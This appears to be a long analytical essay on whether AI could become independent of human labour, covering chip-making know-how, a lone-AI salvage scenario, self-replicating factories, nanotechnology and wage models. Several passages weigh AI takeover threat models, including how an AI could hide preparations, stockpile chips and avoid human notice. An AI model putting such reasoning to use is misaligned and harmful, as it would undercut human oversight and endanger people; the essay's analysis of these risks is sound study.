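Lee thinks that if a chip industry lost all its staff, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart it. His example illustrates the importance of tacit knowledge. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a particular problem, and much of this is not in any textbook.

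Small gaps in this knowledge matter because errors compound over the roughly 1,000 steps it takes to make an advanced chip. If any failure ruins the chip and each step works 99.9% of the time, about 37% of chips come out right. If each step works 99% of the time, about one chip in 23,000 comes out right. A newcomer nearly as good as the old staff at every step might therefore produce almost no working chips.

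Cotra expects companies to have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then. This is persuasive for the settings, because factories record enormous amounts of data about their machines, and an AI trained on a million adjustments might know more than any one engineer. It is less persuasive for knowledge that nobody records, such as the sound a failing pump makes or how tightly to fasten a seal.

Her other answer is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn by trial and error, without needing a record. But experiments in a chip factory are slow. A wafer takes about three months to go through all the steps, so an AI that waited for finished chips before each set of changes would get about four tries a year. It could do much better by testing steps separately and running many experiments in parallel, but it would use up wafers, chemicals and spare parts, and with everyone gone, nobody would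 deliver more.

Lee's estimate of decades is not a reliable guide to how long an AI would take. An AI alone on Earth could take longer, because it would not have the rest of the world's economy to support it, as Lee's survivors would. It could also be quicker, because it might learn far faster than they could and might have practiced for years alongside the original staff. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires an AI to run the whole chain, so each stage should be judged by whether an AI has ever handled a serious breakdown there without human help.

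### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI, and Lee didn't disagree. Cotra wants someone to map the whole stack, count the people, machines and power stations it needs, and then track how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". Globaia has mapped the stages and nearly 400 of the sites, but not the workers.

Any count of the people AI needs would depend on how one defines "needs". If a power station with 500 workers sells a tenth of its electricity to a data centre, one could say that the data centre uses the labour of 50 of them. But if the other customers disappeared, the station would still need most of its 500 workers to run. The same is true of roads, ports and steelworks, which AI shares with everybody else. A count that also included the farmers, doctors and teachers who look after the workers might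 reach hundreds of millions, while one that included only people who work mainly for AI could be well below Cotra's guess.

Cotra wants to know how many people AI needs mostly because the answer affects whether it could take over. If AI needs 30 million people, that is about one in 270 people alive, spread over many countries and trades. An AI could hardly get that many to cooperate without running most of the world's economy. If it needs only 10,000, it could succeed with the cooperation of one person in 820,000.

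A workforce of ten thousand could also live with their families in one small town, which an AI could feed from warehouses for years. The AI's dependence on human workers would then protect only the people in that town. As Lee pointed out, the jobs are too scattered for that for now. Robots could change this by taking over the remote sites first, even if people still did the most delicate work at the centre.

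The number of people needed to keep AI running could also fall without better robots. If designers could get the same work from a tenth of the chips, or if an AI stopped growing, it could run for several years without many of the factories. An AI that had to last only until it had built something better would need far fewer people.

### A solar panel and two robots

This idea underlies the best-known challenge to everything above. The challenge arose in an online discussion of Byrnes (2025), *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay about scenarios in which a small team builds a system that becomes superintelligent within weeks or months on very little computing power. One participant argued that an AI's robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it, and another replied with a thought experiment.

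One participant imagined that everyone dies at once and a single AI survives. It is as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on one chip connected to a solar panel, and controls two robots. Each time the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and each robot they build from scrap speeds up the work. The world would be full of abandoned chips and solar panels. The panels last about 30 years, and the chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. The participant asked what would break within weeks or months.

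The sceptic replied that the power would fail within two weeks at most, but had not realised that the panel was not connected to the grid. After learning this, the sceptic agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly. This was a large concession, because a single AI living on what people left behind would not need the tens of millions of workers who sustain a big and growing AI industry. The scenario still has several weak points.

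Running one H100 accelerator around the clock on solar power would take about nine rooftop panels and a battery. The chip draws 700 watts, according to *Measured from the feed*. A typical panel produces about 400 watts in full sun but averages perhaps 80 over a day and night. The robots would need additional power. Many home solar systems also shut down when the grid does, so someone would have to rewire them. A competent electrician with enough panels could do all this, and the AI would presumably be at least as competent if its robots could handle the wiring.

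**Computing.** The scenario assumes that an AI of this ability fits on one chip. If it needed 10,000 chips, it would use seven megawatts, which would take nearly 90,000 panels to supply, and two robots could not keep such a system running. The leading models of 2026 are too large for a single chip. But the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so this objection may no longer hold in ten years.

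**The first few months.** Two robots are too few, because both could be broken at once, leaving neither able to repair the other. If each is out of action on a tenth of days, and the breakdowns are independent, both will be out on about one day in 100, so this would almost certainly happen within a year. With ten robots, the risk that all are broken at once almost disappears. A robot factory might have a thousand in its warehouse, so an AI that had prepared or was lucky could start with many more than two.

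Another sceptic suspected that each new robot would be less reliable and less precise than the one that built it. Suppose a factory-made robot lasts 12 months and takes 4 months to build a replacement. If each generation lasts only 80% as long as the one before, the sixth will wear out just before it can finish building the seventh. The AI could avoid this by using motors and gears from factory-made machines in every generation. It could take these parts from the millions of existing industrial robots, though many are bolted down far from each other, and collecting the parts would mean driving to each site.

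The robots' lack of skill seems to me a more serious problem than any of these. Supporters of the scenario point out that students have built a $20,000 robot without fingers that can vacuum and cook a meal when a person controls it remotely. Those tasks are much easier than removing a chip from a dead server, repairing its power supply and soldering a cable, and the best general AI model still fails most of a fairly simple set of tasks for two-armed robots. However, an AI in this position could work slowly, spending all day on a job that takes a person ten minutes.

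The AI would have perhaps several decades to learn to make its own chips, because its existing supply would be shrinking. If it could reach ten million accelerators, and they failed at random with a mean life of six years, about 1,000 would be left after 55 years. Leaving most of them switched off in a dry room would make the supply last much longer, but leaking roofs, floods and fires would destroy many before the robots got to them.

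The participant who proposed the scenario thought this was plenty. Human companies design chip factories to make chips cheaply, but an AI with no competitors could accept a slower, simpler method. It could draw circuits with a beam of electrons, using machines far easier to build than ASML's, and make up for their slowness by filling square kilometres with them. The sceptic had guessed earlier that an AI that hadn't first automated the economy would need at least 300 years before it could keep producing robots. If that is roughly right, the chips would run out before then.

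Nobody has tried even the first step, which would be to lock an AI and a few robots in a building full of old electronics and see whether the number of working robots goes up or down. With the robots of 2026, it would surely go down. I find it believable that a much more capable AI would pass this test, but less believable that it could be sure in advance that it would pass. This was Heninger's original point about an AI that kills the people who maintain it.

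The scenario weakens the other half of Heninger's argument, that people would notice an AI preparing to operate without them. He imagined it practising with chip factories and power grids, and Cotra likewise suggests watching for AI systems that take steps towards self-sufficiency. But an AI that planned to rely on scrap for its first few decades would need only some robots, a stock of spare chips and a field of solar panels, which would look like a small data centre from outside.

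## Whether an industry of machines can reproduce itself

An AI that ran on salvaged chips would eventually have to make new ones, along with the machines that make chips and the machines that make those machines. According to an old objection, this is impossible even in principle, because a machine can only make something simpler than itself. For example, the cars built on an assembly line could never build an assembly line themselves.

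John von Neumann took up the objection that a machine can only make machines simpler than itself in a 1948 lecture, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He found it fairly plausible, because a machine that makes another must contain a complete description of it, plus the equipment to read that description and carry it out, and so ought to be the more complicated of the two. But animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones. Von Neumann therefore looked for a design that would let a machine make another as complicated as itself.

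### Von Neumann's machine

His design has four parts:

- The constructor builds any machine for which it has instructions.
- The copier duplicates any set of instructions.
- The controller operates the other two in the right order.
- The description is a set of instructions for building a constructor, a copier and a controller.

The controller first has the constructor build a second constructor, copier and controller from the description. It then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine, and releases that machine. The new machine has everything the first one had, so it can make a third.

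The description covers only the other three parts, so it doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would include another, and so on forever. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and cells work in much the same way. They follow their DNA to make proteins, and they also copy it for their offspring.

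He added that a machine with extra instructions for building a tractor, for example, would make tractors as well as copies of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, traces the idea of a self-copying, general-purpose factory to this work.

Von Neumann later proved his result rigorously, but only for an imaginary grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, point out how little this grid resembles a factory. Building something on it is a kind of information processing, so a machine has to move an object by erasing it and recreating it somewhere else. A machine also can't detect what state an unfamiliar square is in, which makes repairs very difficult.

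The machine in the 1948 lecture is more like a factory, but it floats in a reservoir of about a dozen kinds of ready-made parts. The difficulty of self-reproduction depends heavily on what the parts are. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. In 2005, researchers at Cornell University demonstrated something not much harder, a tower of four cubes that built a second tower from more cubes supplied by people, each already containing a motor and a computer.

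Von Neumann's work therefore answers the objection in principle, but it leaves out mining, refining and making the parts, which is most of what industry does. It also assumes a complete description, which chip factories don't have because so much of what their engineers know is tacit. Richard Laing, who led the NASA team on self-copying machines, showed in the 1970s that a machine could copy an existing machine by inspecting it, without being given a description. This would help a robot copy a gearbox more than a chip, because inspecting a finished chip reveals where its layers are but not all the temperatures and gases used to produce them.

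Copies need not get worse with each generation. In the discussion after his lecture, von Neumann considered a computer that makes one error in every ten billion operations, or about 100 errors in a job of a trillion operations. If three such computers compared results after every step and used the majority result, the chance of the job failing would be about one in 33 million. Instructions can therefore be copied many times with little risk of error. Precise metal parts are harder to reproduce, but nineteenth-century engineers made extremely flat plates without a flatter plate to copy, by comparing three rough ones in pairs and scraping off the high spots.

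### NASA's factory on the Moon

The NASA study tried to design a self-copying factory that started from raw material. In the summer of 1980, Laing's team at the University of Santa Clara in California drew up plans for one that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed". Five robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for a floor. Others would dig soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would separate out metals and other useful materials. One section would cast and machine parts, another would assemble them, and mobile robots would install the new machines around the edge of the factory, which would start as a disc 120 metres across. A roof of solar cells would supply the factory with about 1.7 megawatts of power.

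Setting up would take one working year. After that, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for a complete copy. If every copy did the same, there would be the equivalent of 512 seeds after ten working years. If the factories worked together on each new copy, so that new machines came into use sooner, there would be more than 12,000. After 18 working years, output would be close to 4 billion tonnes a year, roughly what the team thought all human industry produced. (A working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the solar roof produces nothing during the long lunar night.)

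These figures are mostly assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much and partly because a former head of NASA had been using the figure in public. It chose the replication time of one year for similar reasons. Its detailed estimates then gave a total mass of between 63 and 146 tonnes, a range that includes 100. But the lower total allows only 137 kilograms for the whole section that makes parts, which is too little for a chip factory. Freitas and Gilbreath call the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude estimates.

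### What closure measures

The most useful idea in the study is closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a self-reproducing industry can supply for itself. The team distinguished three kinds:

- An industry has matter closure if it can make every material and part that it contains.
- It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build a copy of itself.
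- It has information closure if it can direct all its own processes. A lunar factory that people steer from Earth lacks this, even if it digs up all its own metal.

An industry also has to make enough of each part quickly enough. A factory that makes one perfect bearing a week does not have closure if a copy needs 10,000 bearings within a year.

Closing one gap tends to open others. If the factory can't make a bearing, it needs a bearing machine, which contains other parts the factory can't make. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper from the same study, explain when this process ends. Suppose a design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, half a new kind. The list then grows to 2,000 kinds and stops. If each kind requires 0.9 of a new kind, the list grows to 10,000, and if each requires one or more, it never stops growing.

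The human economy shows that the list of machines needed to make other machines is finite, because people make all their machines with other machines and tools. But it doesn't show how small a self-supporting economy could be. Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size was unknown, and nobody has established it since.

They could calculate how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every chemical element it needed:

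| Materials in the factory | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram of product |
|---|---|---|
| The mix that American industry used in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| The average mix of non-fuel resources that people used | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own simplified design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of the material. Most of the digging is for the rare elements that make up the last few percent. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the chemical plant recovers 93% of every element, even the rare ones.

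The measure also covers only the supply of chemical elements. Lunar soil is about one-fifth silicon, so by this measure the factory would have plenty of material for chips, even if it had no way to make them.

### The missing 2%

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that factories could make 90% to 96% of what they needed by mass. Their designers called the rest "vitamin parts" because, like vitamins, they were small but essential. These factories weren't meant to copy themselves, and even a much higher percentage may not be enough for an industry that keeps doubling.

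An industry of 100,000 tonnes with 98% closure needs 2,000 tonnes from outside to double. The next doubling needs 4,000 tonnes, and ten doublings need about 2 million tonnes in total. If outside suppliers can provide only 2,000 tonnes a year, the industry can add only 100,000 tonnes a year, however large it has become. It no longer grows exponentially, because its growth depends on how fast its suppliers can expand.

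With closure *c*, each tonne from outside supports 1/(1 − *c*) tonnes of new industry, which is 50 tonnes at 98%, 100 at 99%, and 1,000 at 99.9%.

A part's mass is a poor guide to how hard it is to make, though. Suppose a robot weighs 50 kilograms and contains five chips of 10 grams each. A factory that makes everything except the chips has 99.9% closure by mass but can't finish a single robot. Making the missing 50 grams requires some of the most complicated factories in the world and a supply chain that runs through many countries.

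An industry could stockpile chips before its suppliers cut it off. If each robot needed five chips, ten million spare chips would be enough for two million robots. An industry that started with 1,000 robots would reach that limit after about 11 doublings. A stockpile ten times as large would allow only about three more doublings.

The number of working robots would then fall. If chips failed at random after an average life of six years, two million robots would lose about 1.5 million chips in the first year. Even if the robots salvaged good chips from broken machines, about 300,000 of them would be out of action.

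The stockpile therefore matters mainly because it would give the machines time to start making their own chips. Two million robots working day and night would work as many hours as eight million full-time workers. If the robots were as skilled as people, that might be enough to start a small chip industry before the stock ran down, though Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. The stockpile would also be easy to hide, since ten million chips of this size weigh 100 tonnes and would fit in a few lorries.

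### Buying the hard parts first

Later designers tried to avoid sending a whole factory. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes a plan by Justin Lewis-Weber for a small, light factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon and make parts for orbiting solar power stations.

The most detailed plan is in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016, first appeared in 2013), by Metzger, Muscatello and two colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center. Industry on the Moon would develop as if it were starting in the 1700s and catching up. It would begin with about 8 tonnes of equipment that couldn't copy itself: diggers, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people operated from Earth. This equipment would make cruder machines from poor alloys, 2.5 times as heavy as the originals. These machines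 would make better ones, and the process would continue through six generations.

Electronics would come from Earth at first. The third generation would make 90% of its own electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them. In the slower of two main scenarios, 12 tonnes shipped from Earth over about 20 years would lead to 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots on the Moon. In the faster one, 41 tonnes from Earth would lead to as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

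Metzger and colleagues also calculated the effect of never making chips on the Moon. The mass of chips shipped from Earth would grow exponentially along with the industry, and within a few decades even these tiny parts would cost too much to launch.

Metzger and colleagues' model is a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy and production time. It doesn't test whether a robot could do any particular job. 3D printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, and at that speed each generation might take ten years instead of two. They expected casting and other methods to raise production to a kilogram an hour. They also expected that after a couple more decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as easily as people do. The plan depends on that forecast, but they don't describe how a robot would build the machines.

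An AI on Earth could follow the same sequence more cheaply, because it could buy chips in bulk while its robots took over making everything else. But until the last stage, people could stop its growth by refusing to sell it the few parts it still had to buy. This would work only if they knew the buyer was an AI and acted before it had stockpiled enough.

### Three ways to raise closure

**Simpler designs.** The lunar factory in the table needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, compared with 2,984 for ordinary American industry, because its designers cut the number of elements from 84 to 18. Engineers could also standardise motors, replace rare alloys with thicker steel and accept slower machines. Thicker steel would make the machines heavier, however, so they would take longer to copy. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) notes that a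 factory with full closure would also weigh more than one that still got 20% of each copy from Earth, because it would need more kinds of manufacturing process.

A chip that controls a motor can be made with older technology. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, then a student, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in a garage, although he bought the silicon wafers and much of the equipment. If an industry could make four of the five chips in each robot by a similarly crude method, ten million advanced chips would be enough for ten million robots instead of two million.

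Old technology is much less suitable for the AI itself. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, has 80 billion transistors. The Pentium 4, a PC processor from 2000, has 42 million, so it would take about 1,900 of them to match one H100 in transistor count. They would use roughly 100 kilowatts instead of 0.7, and each would be slower. Chips designed for AI would do better, even if they were made with the methods of 2000, but the factories of 2000 were also very complicated.

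**Robots in existing jobs.** The human economy already has closure as long as people are in it. If robots could do everything those people do, they could run the existing mines and chip plants, and nobody would have to invent a compact factory. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do something close to this, and it seems by far the most likely way for an industry on Earth to reach full closure. The industry would mainly lack information closure and capable hands, not materials.

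Its disadvantage is that the robots would have to handle the whole economy's complexity. Automating one part of the economy, even the part that makes robots, isn't enough. Freitas and Zachary reported in 1981 that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was opening a factory where robots would make other robots, with only 100 people supervising. The factory still needed supplies from the rest of Japanese industry. Freitas and Zachary also describe a Japanese government study of a factory capable of "self-reproduction", which would still need people, though a crew of 10 instead of about 750.

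The NASA team listed milestones toward a factory that could make almost anything. The first is a system that copies itself from finished parts and subassemblies. Later ones include doing so while also making another useful product, copying itself from feedstock such as metal bars, and copying itself from raw materials alone. Progress since then has been modest. RepRap, a 3D printer that the British engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing in 2005, prints many of its own plastic parts, but people buy its motors and electronics and assemble it. A group of robots that assembled working copies of themselves from ordinary motors, cables and circuit boards, with no human help, would be a real advance but would reach only the first milestone.

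### Very small machines

Bacteria already copy themselves from raw materials. Many need only sugar, water and a few simple salts, and some can do it in less than an hour. This is why some people expect an AI to skip robots and design microscopic machines that multiply like bacteria.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin explains why such machines appear so often in human extinction scenarios. They would let an AI prepare in secret and act everywhere at once. They would need no human workers, an AI could build them quickly, and they might give it more computing power than chips do. An AI with ordinary robots would lack these advantages, or gain them only after years of construction that would be easy to notice.

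A superintelligence would make this kind of nanotechnology more likely, so the two aren't independent. Someone who gives each a one-in-ten chance therefore shouldn't multiply them to get a one-in-a-hundred chance of both. Turchin thinks many people dismiss the danger because they consider each unlikely and the combination even less likely.

In Turchin's alternative scenario, an AI that secretly controls one country has robots build more robots there, many of them humanoid so that they can operate machinery designed for people. He names chip factories as the main difficulty and suggests that the work might take about a year, although the robotic industry would have to grow to a size comparable with the whole world economy. A year looks far too short, because even if the country began with a twentieth of world output, its industry would have to double more than four times, or about once every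 three months. Turchin concedes that hiding this growth could be difficult.

Cotra and Lee also differed over the microscopic route. Lee had already compared the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra then suggested AI might get past such limits with small, "semi-biological" machines. She imagined superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in the laboratory research, and she found it hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee answered that enough smart AI would probably work something out, but that this might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Their underlying disagreement is about how quickly an AI much more intelligent than any person could make discoveries of that size.

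Scientists had argued about whether such machines were possible long before that. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular devices that would build almost anything, including more assemblers, by guiding reactive molecules into position. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that this could not work. He argued that an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that there isn't room for that many "fingers". He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

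In letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, assemble molecules without them. Smalley responded that enzymes work in water and make the materials of living things, not steel or silicon. Drexler said his devices would not need water, because machinery would bring the molecules together.

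Smalley's argument about fingers does not rule out every design, since living cells already assemble molecules. But cells don't show that a dry, general-purpose assembler is possible, and nobody has built one. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and recommended paying for experiments instead of more theory.

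Cotra's semi-biological machines are more plausible because they would borrow from life, but they would also share some of its limits. Turchin considers programmed organisms that do an AI's work, but objects that the AI itself could not run on them. If he is right, these machines might replace human workers while the AI still needed chips.

Any of these technologies would first need a long series of experiments. Researchers would have to build a device that did one small job reliably, measure how often it failed, and get it to make a working part of itself. They would then have to get it to copy itself completely, and make sure that copies of copies still worked after many generations and outside the laboratory.

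Copying must be very accurate because errors compound, as they do in chip-making. If a copy takes a million steps and any error ruins it, a device that gets 99.9999% of steps right will succeed about 37% of the time, so it must make at least three attempts in its lifetime for the population to grow. Cells survive with much less accurate chemistry because they can correct or tolerate most of their mistakes, and a designer would have to give the machines a similar ability.

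An AI could speed this up by simulating designs and running many experiments at once. But simulations of untried chemistry need to be checked against measurements, which people and robots would take in Cotra's scenario. Until the machines worked, the AI would therefore still depend on a laboratory and on everyone who kept it supplied.

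## Whether software alone could make human work worthless

As long as machines can't reproduce themselves, people will have to mine ore and install circuit breakers, but this doesn't guarantee anyone a decent wage. Software could take over most of the work that people do at computers, and those who lost their jobs would then compete for the remaining ones. AI could still depend on human labor while a great many people were not economically needed.

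Software alone is more likely to make human work worthless if cognitive and physical work are substitutes than if they are complements. Recipes and cooks are complements, so a restaurant that gets a million new recipes but still has one cook serves about as many dinners as before. Video calls are a substitute for flights, so better software can mean less work for pilots.

### A formula for heads and hands

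Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*aC*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *a*)*P*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

- *Y* is total output.
- *C* is the amount of cognitive work, whether people or AI do it.
- *P* is the amount of physical work.
- *a* is the weight of cognitive work in production, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If physical work becomes 1% dearer relative to cognitive work, firms raise the ratio of cognitive to physical work they use by about σ%.

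The two kinds of work are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. (At exactly 1 the formula takes a different form.)

If the weights are equal and σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to *Y* = 2*CP*/(*C* + *P*). An economy that starts with one unit of each kind of work then has an output of 1. The table shows what happens to this economy when AI adds cognitive work and physical work stays the same. The marginal product of physical work is the extra output from a little more of it, which in a competitive market sets what that work earns.

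| Cognitive work | Output if σ = 0.5 | Marginal product of physical work | Marginal product of cognitive work | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.0002 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 | 0 | Unlimited |

The two middle columns also use σ = 0.5. At that value, unlimited cognitive work only doubles output, because physical work is still limited. Physical work becomes four times as valuable, and cognitive work becomes worthless because it is so abundant.

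With an elasticity of 2, output has no ceiling. Physical work's share of income would fall from half to about 9% by the time there is 100 times as much cognitive work, but its marginal product would rise from 0.5 to 2.75. Even if cognitive and physical work were perfect substitutes, more software would not change the value of physical work. In this formula, software alone never makes manual work less valuable, so manual wages would fall only if something else happened, such as an influx of new workers.

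The ceiling on output depends on σ. With equal weights, unlimited cognitive work would multiply output by 1.35 if σ is 0.3, by 2.8 if it is 0.6, and by 512 if it is 0.9.

### When the office workers arrive

People who lose office jobs will look for other work, and manual workers need machinery to work with. Suppose physical output depends on manual workers and machinery in the same way as before, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. The economy starts with one unit each of office workers, manual workers and machinery, and then AI makes cognitive work unlimited.

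| Situation | Pay of a manual worker | Pay of a former office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Office workers stay unemployed | 1.00 | 0 |
| Office workers take manual jobs, with no new machinery | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| The same, but machinery doubles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, but only half the original machinery is available | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the third row, manual workers earn more than they did before AI, even though twice as many people do their jobs. Former office workers earn a little less than they used to. Owners of machinery gain the most, with their share of all income rising from a quarter to two-thirds. Forethought's estimate that moving office workers into manual jobs would double output looks optimistic here, because physical output rises by only a third until there are more machines.

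Firms can build more machinery, and would have a strong incentive to if labour were this plentiful, but they can't easily create more land. If data centres and power stations outbid people for land, workers could end up in the situation shown in the bottom row, earning less than anybody did before AI. They might also be unable to afford a house, even if they could afford any amount of software.

### Why wages might rise and then fall

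Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, built a more detailed model on the same lines. They wanted to turn the dispute between their two fields, AI and economics, into a disagreement about measurable numbers. They count a job as physical if someone has to be there, so surgery and classroom teaching are physical even though they take a lot of thought. They use "intelligence saturation" to mean that each addition of intelligence helps less when the physical side of production stays fixed.

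They set the elasticity between the two kinds of work at 0.6. Nobody has measured it directly, so they borrowed a figure for how easily American manufacturers replace workers with capital. They then held machinery and the amount of AI fixed and let AI take over a growing share of cognitive tasks.

In the model, wages first rise because better thinking makes everyone more productive, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. With the baseline numbers, wages peak at about a third above their starting level, when AI does roughly a third of cognitive tasks. Once AI does all of them, wages are only about 7% higher than at the start. Marinescu has named a similar turning point, according to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, a notice from her university.

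Wages rise and then fall partly because Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to illustrate that pattern. If they raise the weight of physical work from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise throughout. Wages also don't fall if the amount of AI doubles every six months or every two years during a five-year transition. They do fall for a while if it doubles every two years and the two kinds of work are substitutes, with an elasticity of 1.33.

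The model is more useful for showing what would protect wages. Doubling the stock of physical capital makes wages rise faster at first and reach a higher peak. Kording and Marinescu therefore suggest investing in physical capital while slowing automation, and perhaps taxing virtual substitutes for goods and in-person services. The tax would reduce total output, because the substitution it discourages raises output even though it hurts wages.

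### The last few percent of tasks

Two Stanford economists are more sceptical about how much AI can add. In a preliminary draft dated 29 March 2026, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks that is limited by its weak links. If AI performs some tasks without limit and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

[1/(1 − *s*)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

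Here *s* is the share of income that those tasks earned beforehand. Setting both *s* and σ to one half gives the doubling in the earlier example. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity (σ) of 0.3 and assume that cognitive workers earn a third of national income. Unlimited automation of those workers' tasks would then raise output by about 19%, though Jones and Tonetti report 18%.

That is surprisingly little for infinite productivity in a third of the economy. It is probably too low even if σ is right, because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle, when many of them would move to the weak links and strengthen them.

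Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation spreading over time, with AI helping to produce the ideas behind the next round. If machines improve as they have in American business generally, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. If every industry behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030. These results depend on shaky data, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how fast firms had automated tasks, a step they call "heroic".

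Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects mainly to the timing. The fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, but the blog's author expects at least 30% because they think automation will come earlier. This is largely the same disagreement that Cotra and Lee have about robots.

In the simulations, if people remain essential for 3% of tasks forever, the share of income going to owners of capital eventually falls to zero, because machines become so abundant that their output is nearly free. Almost all income then goes to the people doing the last 3%. If machines can do every task, owners of capital end up with all the income. Wages therefore depend heavily on whether Lee is right that companies will automate 99% of a job and keep a person for the rest. But the income would go to everybody only if everybody could do the remaining work.

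In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter for a conference volume, the Yale economist Restrepo assumes that computers can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines they control. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which the economy can grow without. Under this assumption, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work.

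Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model because a worker can earn up to the cost of the computing that would do the same job. But workers' share of income shrinks, because computing keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing and the economy also has 100 units of computing, workers earn half of all income. If the economy has 9,900 units, they earn 1%, although their pay may buy as much as before.

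Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AI. If they did, some could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. The argument holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

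None of this describes software-only AI, because Restrepo's computers can operate machines that do physical work. His account of the transition is still relevant to electricians, whose wages could peak the year before robots can do their work. If computing is already plentiful and only the know-how is missing, people with a scarce skill earn a premium until machines can do the last task that requires it, and then their pay drops suddenly.

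### What the job figures show

Estimates of how much work is physical vary with the definition. Kording and Marinescu cite a finding that 60% of American workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023, about 30% of workers needed their feet or legs for their jobs, and 34% did not use a keyboard. Manual occupations accounted for 44% of jobs but 30% of earnings.

If the other 70% of earnings all came from cognitive work, and wages make up about two-thirds of national income, then cognitive workers earn about 47% of national income, not the third that Jones and Tonetti assume. Their formula would then give a gain of 31% instead of 19%. This is an upper limit, because the 70% includes surgeons and others who have to work in person.

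Payroll records do not yet show mass displacement of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed American firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

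Young workers have done much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the rest. This leaves the exposed group 19% smaller than if it had kept pace. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the adjustment has been in employment rather than base pay.

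Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this divergence. Some of it began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is weaker in national surveys than in their sample. But it has kept widening, so a temporary disturbance such as high interest rates is a less convincing explanation.

Another comparison is more favorable to office work. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) compares average American employment in 2017–19 with the average from January 2023 to June 2026. Employment fell by an estimated 2.6% in occupations with no exposure to AI and rose by 9.3% in those with an exposure score of 3.5, with men accounting for nearly all of the increase. Both sets of figures can be right, because much of the growth Smith found may have happened before ChatGPT existed, and because her figures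 cover workers of all ages.

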